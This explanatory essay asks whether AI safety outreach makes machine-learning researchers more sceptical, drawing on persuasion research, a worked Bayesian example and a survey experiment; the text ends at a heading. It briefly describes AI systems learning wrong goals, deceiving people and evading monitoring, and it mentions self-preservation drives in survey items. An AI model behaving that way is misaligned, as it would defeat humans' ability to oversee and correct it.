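# Backlash risks in AI safety outreach to researchers at technology companies and academic labs

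## What outreach to AI researchers is, and what would count as backlash

Outreach to AI researchers is any attempt by people concerned about the risks of AI to inform or persuade the researchers who build it. Talks, readings, open letters and conversations over lunch all count. The subject is usually the possibility that humans will lose control of very capable AI systems. The people doing outreach hope that researchers will take this seriously and perhaps help prevent it.

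They also worry about doing harm. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts. The mistakes they most often saw in their own movement included "putting people off by pushing weird or extreme views", though there was no consensus on any single mistake. Backlash is any outcome in which outreach leaves its audience, or the audience's community, less receptive than they would have been without it. An irritated listener or a hostile comment thread may be a sign of backlash but is not enough to establish it.

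### Who reaches out, and to whom

Researchers are an important audience partly because they work so close to the technology. Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes them well placed to notice new risks and develop technical remedies. Donors have acted on a similar view. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the danger of AI seriously, and that the money created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

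Some people who do this outreach now work alongside the researchers they want to persuade. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) summarises a March 2026 workshop at which the research non-profit FAR.AI brought together more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts. The speakers included safety researchers from Google DeepMind, professors and people from independent organisations. Rohin Shah of DeepMind told theorists that they could help colleagues who run experiments by picking topics that practitioners care about, making testable predictions and allowing for the cost of computing power.

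Much outreach happens on a smaller scale. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, during Hobbhahn's master's degree and doctorate in Tübingen, Germany. Hobbhahn also gave an introductory talk in the lab and another to a European machine-learning network, co-founded a reading group, and stood beside a poster titled "AI safety introduction—questions welcome" at two gatherings of 150 to 200 doctoral students each.

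The non-profit Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 machine-learning professionals a week, and between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-to-one calls with 311 of them, averaging 37 minutes. Its invitation, *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*, addressed professors, doctoral students, and researchers or engineers in industry. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. When asked why funders had not been keener, its staff suggested that some feared poor outreach would make senior people less interested in safety, but stressed that this was only a guess.

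### The claim

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

Definitions of AGI vary, so two researchers who disagree about how far off it is may have different systems in mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as systems that equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) told survey respondents to think of systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

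Outreach tries to convey, roughly, that an AI system can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing, because developers shape it by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

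The worry is about a system that has a wrong goal and can also make long plans, deceive people and evade the tools that monitor it, since a weak system with a wrong goal would only be a nuisance. Bengio and colleagues write that humans would lose control only if such a system had the necessary capabilities and a tendency to use them harmfully, and if people had given it enough access to do damage. They report that some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI will never gain the required abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

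Because experts disagree, "backlash" has to be a neutral term. Here it means that a listener becomes less receptive, possibly for good reasons. It includes a researcher who hears the full argument, finds a flaw in it and becomes less worried.

### One listener, several outcomes

Mira, a hypothetical listener, trains language models at a large technology company. She puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 5%, has no opinion of the people who warn about it, and would read a paper on the subject if a colleague sent her one. A safety researcher gives a lunchtime talk at her company.

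The talk may have *no effect*. Mira leaves at 5% and thinks no more about it. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015), a review of research across psychology, marketing and communication, distinguishes a lack of attitude change from motivated resistance, in which people work to keep the attitude they have. Mira could leave at 5% after an hour of answering email or an hour of composing a rebuttal to every slide, so the number alone doesn't show whether she resisted.

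In *belief backfire*, she leaves believing the claim less than before, at 2%. Fransen and colleagues describe "boomerang" effects of this sort and trace them to reactance, the resistance people put up when they feel a message is meant to limit their freedom to decide. Backfire can also happen through inoculation, in which hearing a weak version of an argument leaves people better able to resist a strong one.

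Alternatively, her estimate stays at 5% but her opinion of the speaker drops sharply. This is *messenger derogation*, in which listeners think worse of the speaker or the speaker's field, whether or not their belief about the risk changes. Fransen and colleagues explain that this takes less effort than rebutting the argument, because the listener only has to judge the source. It can also spread from one person to a group. If Mira decides that "AI safety people" are cranks, she will take the next speaker less seriously.

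Mira may also start *avoiding the topic*, for example by skipping the follow-up seminar and deleting the reading list. The review gives the similar example of shoppers who cross the street to avoid a salesperson. This can happen even if her beliefs haven't changed, and it means she won't hear later arguments.

Sometimes outreach damages a group's norms. Mira's colleagues joke about the talk for a week, and a new intern who did not attend concludes that raising the subject would be embarrassing. A *community norm* against it has formed, even if nobody's private estimate of the risk has fallen. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), a blog post, includes a public statement of such a norm. It quotes a press report of a debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that those who worried were philosophers,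 social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea was "very much a fringe argument". A young researcher in the room would have learned that the profession frowned on such worries, whatever they thought of the reasoning. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) recommends cultivating norms in AI communities that favour beneficial designs, but the same social pressure can also work against them.

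A speaker who fears backlash may become too agreeable. *Dilution* means making a message so palatable that listeners approve of it without learning the claim it was meant to convey. For example, Mira enjoys a talk on making models more robust, rates it highly, and leaves unaware that anyone is worried about losing control of AI. Hobbhahn advises starting from a technical problem such as interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, and building from there. This is not dilution if the speaker eventually makes the intended claim. But Hobbhahn also met people who preferred to relabel their existing research as safety work without substantially changing it.

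The last possibility is *attraction to building the technology*. Mira believes everything the speaker said about how powerful AGI would be and asks for a transfer to the team trying to build it.

| Outcome | Is it backlash? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | No | Beliefs and behaviour like those of people who missed the talk |
| Belief backfire | Yes | A lower estimate of the risk |
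| Messenger derogation | Yes | Lower ratings of the speaker or the field |
| Avoidance | Yes | Fewer replies, less reading, empty seats at later events |
| Community norm | Yes, in the group | What people feel able to raise at work, including those who never heard the talk |
| Dilution | Usually not: the listener is no less open than before | Whether the listener can state the claim |
| Attraction to building | Yes, if concern about the risk no longer guides what she does | Job moves and choice of projects |

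### Belief, interest and action

*Receptiveness* is willingness to take the risk argument seriously, and a researcher can show it in belief, in interest or in action. Researchers often show one of these without the others. Hobbhahn found that even academics who agreed that safety was a very big problem, and who knew how they could contribute, rarely changed what they did, because they had papers to publish and careers to protect.

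Interest is also a poor guide to belief. Gates (2022) reported researchers' reactions to a set of readings in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, and one commenter asked how far each reading had shifted their views on existential risk, which is a different question from whether they found it compelling. Beliefs about risk also need to be measured separately from one another. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked their audience separately how likely a catastrophe was, how confident they were in that estimate, and how high a priority the problem should be.

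Whether outreach seems to have succeeded can depend on what an evaluator measures. An evaluator who recorded only Mira's approval of the talk would count dilution as a success, and one who recorded only her belief in powerful AI would count her move to the AGI team as a success.

### Less receptive than what?

The words "than if it had not happened" are an important part of the definition of backlash. Baum likewise says that a measure backfires when it leads to worse outcomes than no measure at all. His example is a constitutional ban on burning the American flag, which some people believe would lead to more flag burning by making it a protest against censorship.

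Nobody can observe the same audience both with and without a talk, so a researcher needs a *comparison group* of similar people who did not get the message. Suppose Mira's colleagues rate their concern from 0 to 100, and those who attend average 40 before the talk and 44 a month later. During that month a startling new model came out, and similar researchers who heard no talk went from 40 to 50. The talk therefore lowered its audience's concern by six points, although it appeared to raise it by four. If the comparison group had instead dropped from 40 to 30 while the audience dropped only to 36, the talk would have raised concern by six points even though the audience's average fell.

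Field notes that the release of ChatGPT caused such a shift in how survey participants saw progress towards human-level AI. To guard against the problem, Field randomly assigned respondents to one of four readings, including a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce comes from what they read.

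However, comparison groups can miss backlash that spreads from one group to the other. If half of Mira's team hears the talk and then mocks it in front of the other half, both halves may become equally less receptive to the subject, and the difference between them will be zero. A researcher would have to compare whole teams or departments to detect a community norm.

A separate difficulty is *self-selection*, the distortion that arises when people who attend, reply or take part differ from those who do not. Arkose reported that 78% of professionals said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That figure covers only the 52% who gave feedback straight afterwards, so about 41% of those it called are known to have reported a benefit. Few people got as far as a call, since the overall response rate to Arkose's invitations was 2.3%. Some of the rest were no doubt busy,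 but others may have found the email annoying, and there is no way to tell how many.

Field's survey had a wider reach, with 111 responses from 1,090 invitations (about 10%). Kestin and Soares could match answers from before and after their event for 89 people, all of whom had chosen to attend a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Self-selection tends to hide avoidance, because people who want nothing to do with a subject seldom fill in questionnaires about it. It does not always make outreach look better, because committed opponents may attend or reply in order to object.

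### Why researchers may not react like the public

Most research on persuasion concerns the general public, and AI researchers differ from the public in ways that could matter. They know the technology, so they can spot careless technical claims that others would miss, though they may know little about the arguments for risk. They also have a professional stake in the field. Hobbhahn found post-docs and professors the most dismissive, and suggested that this was because their status depends on their current field. Hobbhahn also suggested that people who had worked with machine learning for years had seen waves of hype fade and had learned to distrust anyone who promised highly capable AI. Hobbhahn warned against relying on these observations, which came from a handful of conversations, including some with professors who were intrigued.

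That experience is now dated. Vael Gates carried out the 97 interviews behind the *"AI Risk Discussions" website* in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. In that year's pitch, Hobbhahn asked listeners to consider how good GPT-3 already was. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that show how much models have improved since then. GPT-3.5, the model in the original ChatGPT, could complete programming tasks that took a person about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

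By November 2026, the figure for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That is close to 5,000 times the length GPT-3.5 could handle. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

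A researcher who called the argument speculative in early 2022, when AI systems were far weaker, might answer differently today. Field warned in 2025 that survey results only a few years old might no longer hold. First-hand impressions of what works might also be out of date. Hobbhahn found the conversations much easier in 2022 than three years earlier, but could not say how much of the change came from a better pitch, being more senior, or improvements in the models.

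## Why a warning might make researchers more sceptical

Some people think that making the case for AI risk badly is worse than not making it at all. They rely on four premises. A researcher who first meets the subject through a bad talk will keep judging it by that talk. Poor outreach is common. Senior researchers shape their field, so one irritated professor can turn a whole laboratory against the subject. Lost audiences are hard to win back. Anyone who accepts all four premises has reason to leave outreach to a few skilled speakers, or to wait until the evidence is stronger.

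Whether outreach does net harm depends on how many talks are poor, how much damage a poor talk does, and how long that damage lasts. If a poor talk sets a listener back three times as far as a good talk moves her forward, outreach does net harm when more than a quarter of talks are poor. If the damage mostly wears off, so that a poor talk sets her back only as far as a good one moves her forward, more than half would have to be poor.

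Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. It grants that discussing the idea draws attention to AI safety, but warns that using such an emotive issue may backfire.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that poor outreach is common is based on testimony, such as that in *Big Picture AI Safety*, and on guesses, such as Arkose staff's guess about funders' fears. Neither source gives the share of talks that go badly, which is needed to support the claim.

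There is some historical evidence that senior researchers have influence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits a handful of established academics with bringing alignment to mainstream machine-learning researchers. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre at Berkeley. A few respected people could presumably also discourage interest in the subject. But according to the same article, many of today's most prominent alignment researchers trace their decision to join the field partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an independent research institute and wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. Outreach can evidently reach younger people without going through professors.

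It is less clear whether first impressions last. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) reviews evidence that the effects of a single message often fade. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011 to rebut the myth that he was born abroad, more Americans believed he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. If the effect of such definitive evidence can fade within a year or so, the effect of a lunchtime talk, good or bad, may too. Nyhan argues that people drift back to the views that their own side keeps repeating. For a researcher, colleagues' opinions would then matter more than the memory of one speaker. This evidence concerns factual beliefs, though, and a low opinion of a person or a movement might last longer.

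Hobbhahn's easier conversations in 2022 suggest that the profession as a whole could still be won over, but they don't show whether individual researchers who had been annoyed in 2019 ever changed their minds.

Caution also has drawbacks. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's social cues, so people who act as if their concern were shameful invite others to treat it that way. This is an advocate's advice, and an experiment might not support it. But researchers will still hear about AI risk if a speaker stays silent, and their first impression may come from newspapers, films or colleagues who think it is nonsense.

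The argument for caution also needs an explanation of how a warning would make a researcher more sceptical. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in his 1966 theory of reactance that people try to restore a threatened freedom, often by holding on more tightly to whatever someone else wants them to give up.

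The wording of a warning can be enough to provoke reactance. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested messages about flossing and heavy drinking on students. They found that reactance was best understood as a mixture of anger and silent arguing back, and that students who reacted this way were less persuaded. Other researchers have reported reactance to statements of scientific consensus.

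Reactance, the urge to resist pressure, depends more on how hard a speaker pushes than on the quality of the argument. A well-reasoned talk that ends by telling a researcher to leave her job could provoke more reactance than a rambling one that ends by asking what she thinks. If reactance is the main danger, speakers should worry more about what they demand at the end than about flaws in their slides.

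### Inoculation

William McGuire developed the theory of inoculation in the early 1960s, by analogy with vaccines. He tested it on beliefs that people had almost never heard challenged, such as the belief that they should brush their teeth after every meal. People who first read weak attacks on such a belief, together with refutations, resisted a later, stronger attack better than people who had read only arguments for it.

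Later researchers used inoculation to protect people from misleading arguments. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017) reports that exposing misleading argument techniques reduces their influence.

A poor talk could accidentally make researchers dismiss better arguments later. Suppose Mira first hears about AI risk from a student who tells her that computers will wake up and hate us. She thinks of a rebuttal in seconds. A year later, a colleague explains how a system can learn the wrong goal in training, which has nothing to do with hatred or waking up. Mira recognises the topic, remembers her old rebuttal and stops listening.

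This is plausible, but it differs from the experiments in two ways. McGuire supplied the refutations, whereas a poor speaker leaves listeners to find their own. A sceptical professor who presents students with the silliest version of the argument and then refutes it is much closer to the original design. McGuire also deliberately chose beliefs that nobody had questioned. Many AI researchers may have had that kind of confidence in their field in 2015, but it is hard to work in AI in 2026 without having heard that it might be dangerous, so the mechanism probably matters most for new students.

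### Fear

Warnings of human extinction are frightening, and fear might make people avoid the subject. This idea goes back to a 1953 study by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises the defensive reactions they identified: avoiding thinking about the topic, becoming aggressive towards the communicator, and forgetting the message and playing down the threat. These reactions are more like avoidance and messenger derogation than a considered change of belief.

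A later theory, the extended parallel process model, is intended to predict when this will happen. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of stories designed to prevent heavy drinking, explains that the model distinguishes two responses to a threat. In *danger control*, people take steps to avert it. In *fear control*, they deal with the unpleasant feeling instead, for example by resisting the message. The theory implies that speakers should include an *efficacy statement*, which reassures listeners that they can do something and that it would help. AI risk looks like a hard case, since the threat could hardly be larger and individual researchers can't protect themselves with anything like a vaccine.

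The evidence on fear is more encouraging than the theory suggests. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles containing 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw such a message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The paper identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

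They also tested whether a frightening message without an efficacy statement does harm or merely works less well. The data supported only the second claim. On this evidence, a talk that frightened Mira and offered her nothing to do would be less effective than it could have been, but not harmful. The data also did not support the old idea that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones.

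Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear, so the meta-analysis provides much weaker evidence about the effects of fear itself than about the effects of frightening messages. The messages worked better when they recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a habit. Choosing safer research projects for the rest of one's career is closer to a habit, so the results may apply less well to it.

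Critics dispute even the main result. *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (Kok, Peters and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the evidence and concluded that it did not support the claim that fear appeals have positive effects. *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (White and Albarracín, 2018) replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Albarracín had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis.

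Few studies of fear appeals measure what people do afterwards. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behaviour. In that study, researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening content, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated. Academics who agree with Hobbhahn and then carry on as before fit this pattern of agreement without a change in behaviour. However, the critics dispute whether fear appeals help, which is a separate question from whether they make people more sceptical.

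In one often-cited experiment, a warning did appear to backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017) describes how pictures of sick children, meant to show the dangers of not vaccinating, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The 2017 study tested similar strategies and also reported backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) repeated that study with better measurements, asking several questions about each belief instead of one, and asking them before the message, straight after it and a week later. In the repeat, neither the frightening material nor the repetition of myths produced the reported backfire.

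### Threats to professional identity

AI researchers might also resist a warning because of what it implies about them. Henri Tajfel and John Turner's 1979 social identity theory holds that people tend to see their own group favourably and to act in ways that set it apart from rival groups. If a researcher thinks of herself as someone who builds useful things, a speaker who calls her field a danger to everyone is also implying that she is part of the danger. She may defend the field without thinking much about the argument.

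Group identity can divide even people who agree that AI needs more oversight. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures and deeply felt criticism from many people who work on AI policy. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that the dispute revealed an identity-based conflict between those most concerned about AI's existing harms and those most concerned about future dangers. This is an interpretation of one episode, and it does not show whether anyone changed their mind about the risk.

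Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for a related prediction from terror management theory. According to the theory, people respond to reminders of death by protecting their self-esteem. Frightening messages that mention death should therefore work less well when following them means giving up something that makes people feel good about themselves. An extinction warning meant to persuade a successful researcher to stop their research fits that description closely. However, the messages studied were mostly about health, and giving up a suntan, for example, is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a research programme.

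### How often do beliefs backfire?

The best-known evidence that facts can backfire comes from American politics. In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler had 130 students read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war in words that implied Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction (*When Corrections Fail*, 2010). For about half the students, chosen at random, the story then described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons before the invasion.

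Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed that Iraq had possessed the weapons, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. The conservative result was statistically significant, but it came from 33 people split between two groups, so a few different answers would have changed it a lot.

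Nyhan and Reifler proposed that people who argue hard against unwelcome information may end up with more reasons for their original view than they had before. This could easily happen to an AI researcher who spends a talk thinking up objections.

The backfire effect was already unreliable in Nyhan and Reifler's own experiments. When they ran a modified version in spring 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A correction about Bush's tax cuts did backfire, raising the share of conservatives who thought the cuts had increased government revenue from 36% to 67%. A correction about stem cell research failed to persuade liberals but did not backfire. Nyhan later counted two backfires in five experiments and described such effects as extremely rare in practice.

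Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, made the largest attempt to find more cases of backfire. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected claims on 52 issues, choosing polarised topics where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired.

Measurement error may explain much of the disagreement. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) found that 37% of single-question measures showed backfire, compared with 8% of measures that used several questions. Answers to a single question are noisy, so someone who happens to give an unusually low answer the first time will probably give a higher one the second time, even if her opinion hasn't changed. In a study of corrections, the higher answer looks like stronger belief in the myth.

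The same thing could happen in reverse after a talk on AI risk. Suppose Mira usually puts the risk at about 5% but writes down 15% before the talk because she has just read an alarming article. If she writes 5% afterwards, the talk will appear to have backfired.

In two experiments reported in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues asked 388 and 532 people to rate 21 false claims and then rate them again three weeks later. One group received corrections in between and the other did not. No claim backfired more in the corrected group than in the uncorrected one. Apparent backfire was most common for claims that people rated inconsistently, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between consistency and the rate of backfire. It was no more common for claims that people considered important or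 had believed strongly, which fits poorly with the idea that people entrench themselves when a message challenges something they care about.

Belief backfire no longer looks like something to expect by default, though researchers have not entirely given up on it. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, a 2026 study, calls it "a hypothesized phenomenon".

Two features of AI outreach might still make it an exception, the first being its audience. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* suggests that backfire may occur mainly among "the cognitively-inclined", who can invent new counterarguments, and AI researchers are good at that. The evidence is mixed. Nyhan and Reifler found that political knowledge did not alter how ideology affected responses to their corrections. But the 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues lists an experiment in which a correction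 about "death panels" in US healthcare backfired among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin.

A warning about AI catastrophe also differs from a correction in its message. Corrections concern matters on which the evidence is already clear, but the chance of a catastrophe is a disputed forecast, so a listener has much more room to disagree without ignoring any fact.

These experiments also mostly measure belief. Nyhan notes that people sometimes accept a correction but distrust its source or interpret it in a way that leaves their political opinions unchanged. Mira could likewise accept that a model had learned the wrong goal in an experiment and still decide that the speaker was exaggerating. The rarity of belief backfire is therefore little reassurance about messenger derogation or avoidance.

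### When becoming more sceptical is reasonable

A listener who hears a bad argument and becomes less worried may be reasoning well. Suppose Mira thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk is real, and an expert is about to make the case for it. She expects a strong argument with probability 0.8 if the risk is real, because there would be a good case to make, and 0.4 if it is not, because clever people can make false claims sound convincing.

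In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one, the risk is real in 50, and the expert gives a strong argument in 40 of those (80%). The risk is not real in the other 950, and the expert gives a strong argument in 380 of those (40%).

| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is real | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Risk is not real | 380 | 570 | 950 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |
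| Chance that the risk is real | 40 ÷ 420 ≈ 9.5% | 10 ÷ 580 ≈ 1.7% | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |

If the argument is strong, Mira should raise her estimate to about 9.5%. If it is weak, she should lower it to about 1.7%, since an expert with a good case would probably have made a better one. Before the talk, the average of her possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, is

0.42 × 9.5% + 0.58 × 1.7% ≈ 4% + 1% = 5%.

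The average estimate Mira expects to have after the talk has to equal her estimate before it. If she expected the talk to lower her estimate on average, she should have lowered it already.

Mira therefore has a 58% chance of leaving less worried than she arrived, even though she has no bias against the argument. An evaluator who only counted the listeners who became more sceptical could not distinguish her from someone reacting with hostility to the speaker. A better test would randomly assign listeners to different versions of a talk, each graded beforehand by independent judges. If people became less worried after a version the judges had rated strong, psychological backfire would be a much better explanation.

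In this example, people who believe in the risk also have a reason to speak. If the risk is real, Mira will hear a strong argument 80% of the time, and her estimate will rise to about 8% on average. If it is not real, her estimate will fall slightly, to about 4.8%. Competent, honest outreach tends to move a reasonable listener towards the truth. Caution is justified only if something might go wrong, for example if the speaker cannot make the argument properly.

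Suppose the speaker is an undergraduate who would give a weak argument nine times out of ten whether or not the risk was real. A weak argument from this speaker is no evidence about the risk, so Mira should stay at 5%. But if she mistakes the undergraduate for a leading expert, she will drop to 1.7%. Much of the harm from poor outreach may come from this sort of mistake. Wood and Porter mention a similar possibility in a footnote, that a weak correction might inadvertently reveal how weak its case is. A novice could limit the damage by admitting their inexperience and naming someone who makes the case better.

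On the same numbers, after a weak argument from one expert, a strong argument from a second would bring Mira back up to 3.4%, and another strong one would take her to 6.6%, assuming that the experts prepared their arguments independently. The damage can be repaired, but it takes more than one good talk. The order of the talks makes no difference to a listener who reasons this way, so a strong talk followed by a weak one would also leave her at 3.4%. The case for caution gives first impressions a special power, which they would have only if hearing the weak talk first left her below 3.4%.

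### Baum's account of how to motivate researchers

Baum discussed backlash while considering how to get AI researchers to choose designs that are safe and good for society. *Extrinsic* measures, in his terms, impose constraints or incentives from outside, such as a law that forbids a design or a grant that rewards one. *Intrinsic* measures make researchers want to choose beneficial designs themselves. Most earlier proposals had been extrinsic, but Baum argued that intrinsic measures were at least as important, partly because people's feelings about a rule can determine whether it works.

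Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed even though the authorities rarely enforce them. By contrast, some people fear that a ban on flag burning would backfire. Incentives can also meet resistance. American environmentalists have long proposed taxes on pollution, partly because they hoped industry would accept them more readily than outright limits, but industry has largely avoided the taxes as well.

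Outreach is an intrinsic measure, which works by persuading researchers, but audiences may expect it to lead to an extrinsic one, such as a legal restriction. If a speaker explains a danger and then calls for a law against the listener's current project, the listener has a reason to reject the explanation in order to resist the law. Brehm's theory of psychological reactance would predict this too.

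Baum recommended using respected messengers, framing messages to make beneficial AI appealing, and attaching stigma to AI that is not beneficial. Stigma may discourage dangerous work, but it could also undermine the other two approaches, because the people doing that work may feel that the speaker's side looks down on them, and look down on it in return.

There had been little research on how to promote beneficial AI, so Baum borrowed examples from other subjects, such as environmental protection. Those examples show that backlash can happen, but they give little idea of how likely it is among AI researchers. Most dog owners, for instance, already agree that pavements should be clean, whereas an AI researcher may not agree that there is a danger.

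Experiments on political corrections give only modest support to the advice about respected messengers. *Processing political misinformation* (2017) found that the source of a correction mattered less than expected, and less than whether people supported the politician who had made the original claim. Nyhan and Reifler attributed identical stories to either the New York Times or Fox News and detected no difference in how well the corrections worked. They suspected the label at the top of the page was too subtle. An hour with a colleague whose work Mira admires would be a much stronger test of whether the messenger matters.

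## Tests of reading material on AI researchers

Talks are harder to study than texts because the speaker's manner and the audience's questions change each time, while every reader of a text gets the same words. Two small studies have tested written material on AI researchers. Field measured whether readers changed their minds. In a 2022 pilot, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked readers how much they liked and agreed with each item.

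### Field's experiment

Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. Among the participants who gave their occupation, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. These percentages are consistent with 86 people, of whom only about 14 came from industry. The experiment therefore mainly tested academics, and it included too few company researchers to analyse separately.

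Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Survey software then gave each of them one of four passages at random, which took less than five minutes to read. Afterwards they said whether they had found it plausible and convincing, and rated the nine statements again. The passages were:

- *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), by Stuart Russell, whose AI textbook many researchers studied from. The excerpt summarises the worry about alignment.
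- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a well-known warning about technology that concentrates on technologies other than AI.
- *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which describes a dramatic near future in vivid and emotional terms.
- A WIRED magazine article, which served as the baseline. Knight (2024), in *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI*, wrote about preventing the misuse of AI.

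Only the passages by Russell and Aschenbrenner made a case focused on AI, so roughly half the participants read one. The baseline passage, Knight's article, was not entirely neutral. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists it among its press coverage. If reading about misuse made people slightly more worried, comparisons with the baseline group would understate the effect of the other passages.

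Field took the nine statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 of Gates's interviews. The table shows how participants answered before reading anything.

| Statement | Agreed | Average (1 to 5) | A more worried reader would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | Lower |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 57% | 3.34 | Unclear |
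| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | Unclear |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.06 | Lower |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 | Lower |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | Lower |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.39 | Higher |
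| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | Lower |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | Higher |

Most of the averages were close to the midpoint of 3, so opinions could have moved in either direction. Average agreement that researchers should be concerned started at 3.92 and could fall much further than it could rise, so a severe backfire should have been easy to see on that question.

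Backlash did not appear. After reading, participants were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say researchers should be concerned, but these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The four passages produced similar results.

Field suggests that participants held stable worldviews and may have been defensive about them. That is possible, but so are more mundane explanations. Five minutes of reading may be too little to change a professional's mind, especially if the argument is already familiar. Participants had also answered the same questions a few minutes earlier, and some may have repeated their answers to seem consistent. Field could have tested for this by asking some participants for their opinions only after the reading.

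The passages may also not have addressed readers' actual disagreements. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant replied that the current approach does not lead to general AI. Another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Explaining how an AI might acquire the wrong goal gives neither of them much reason to change their mind.

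### What readers liked and disliked

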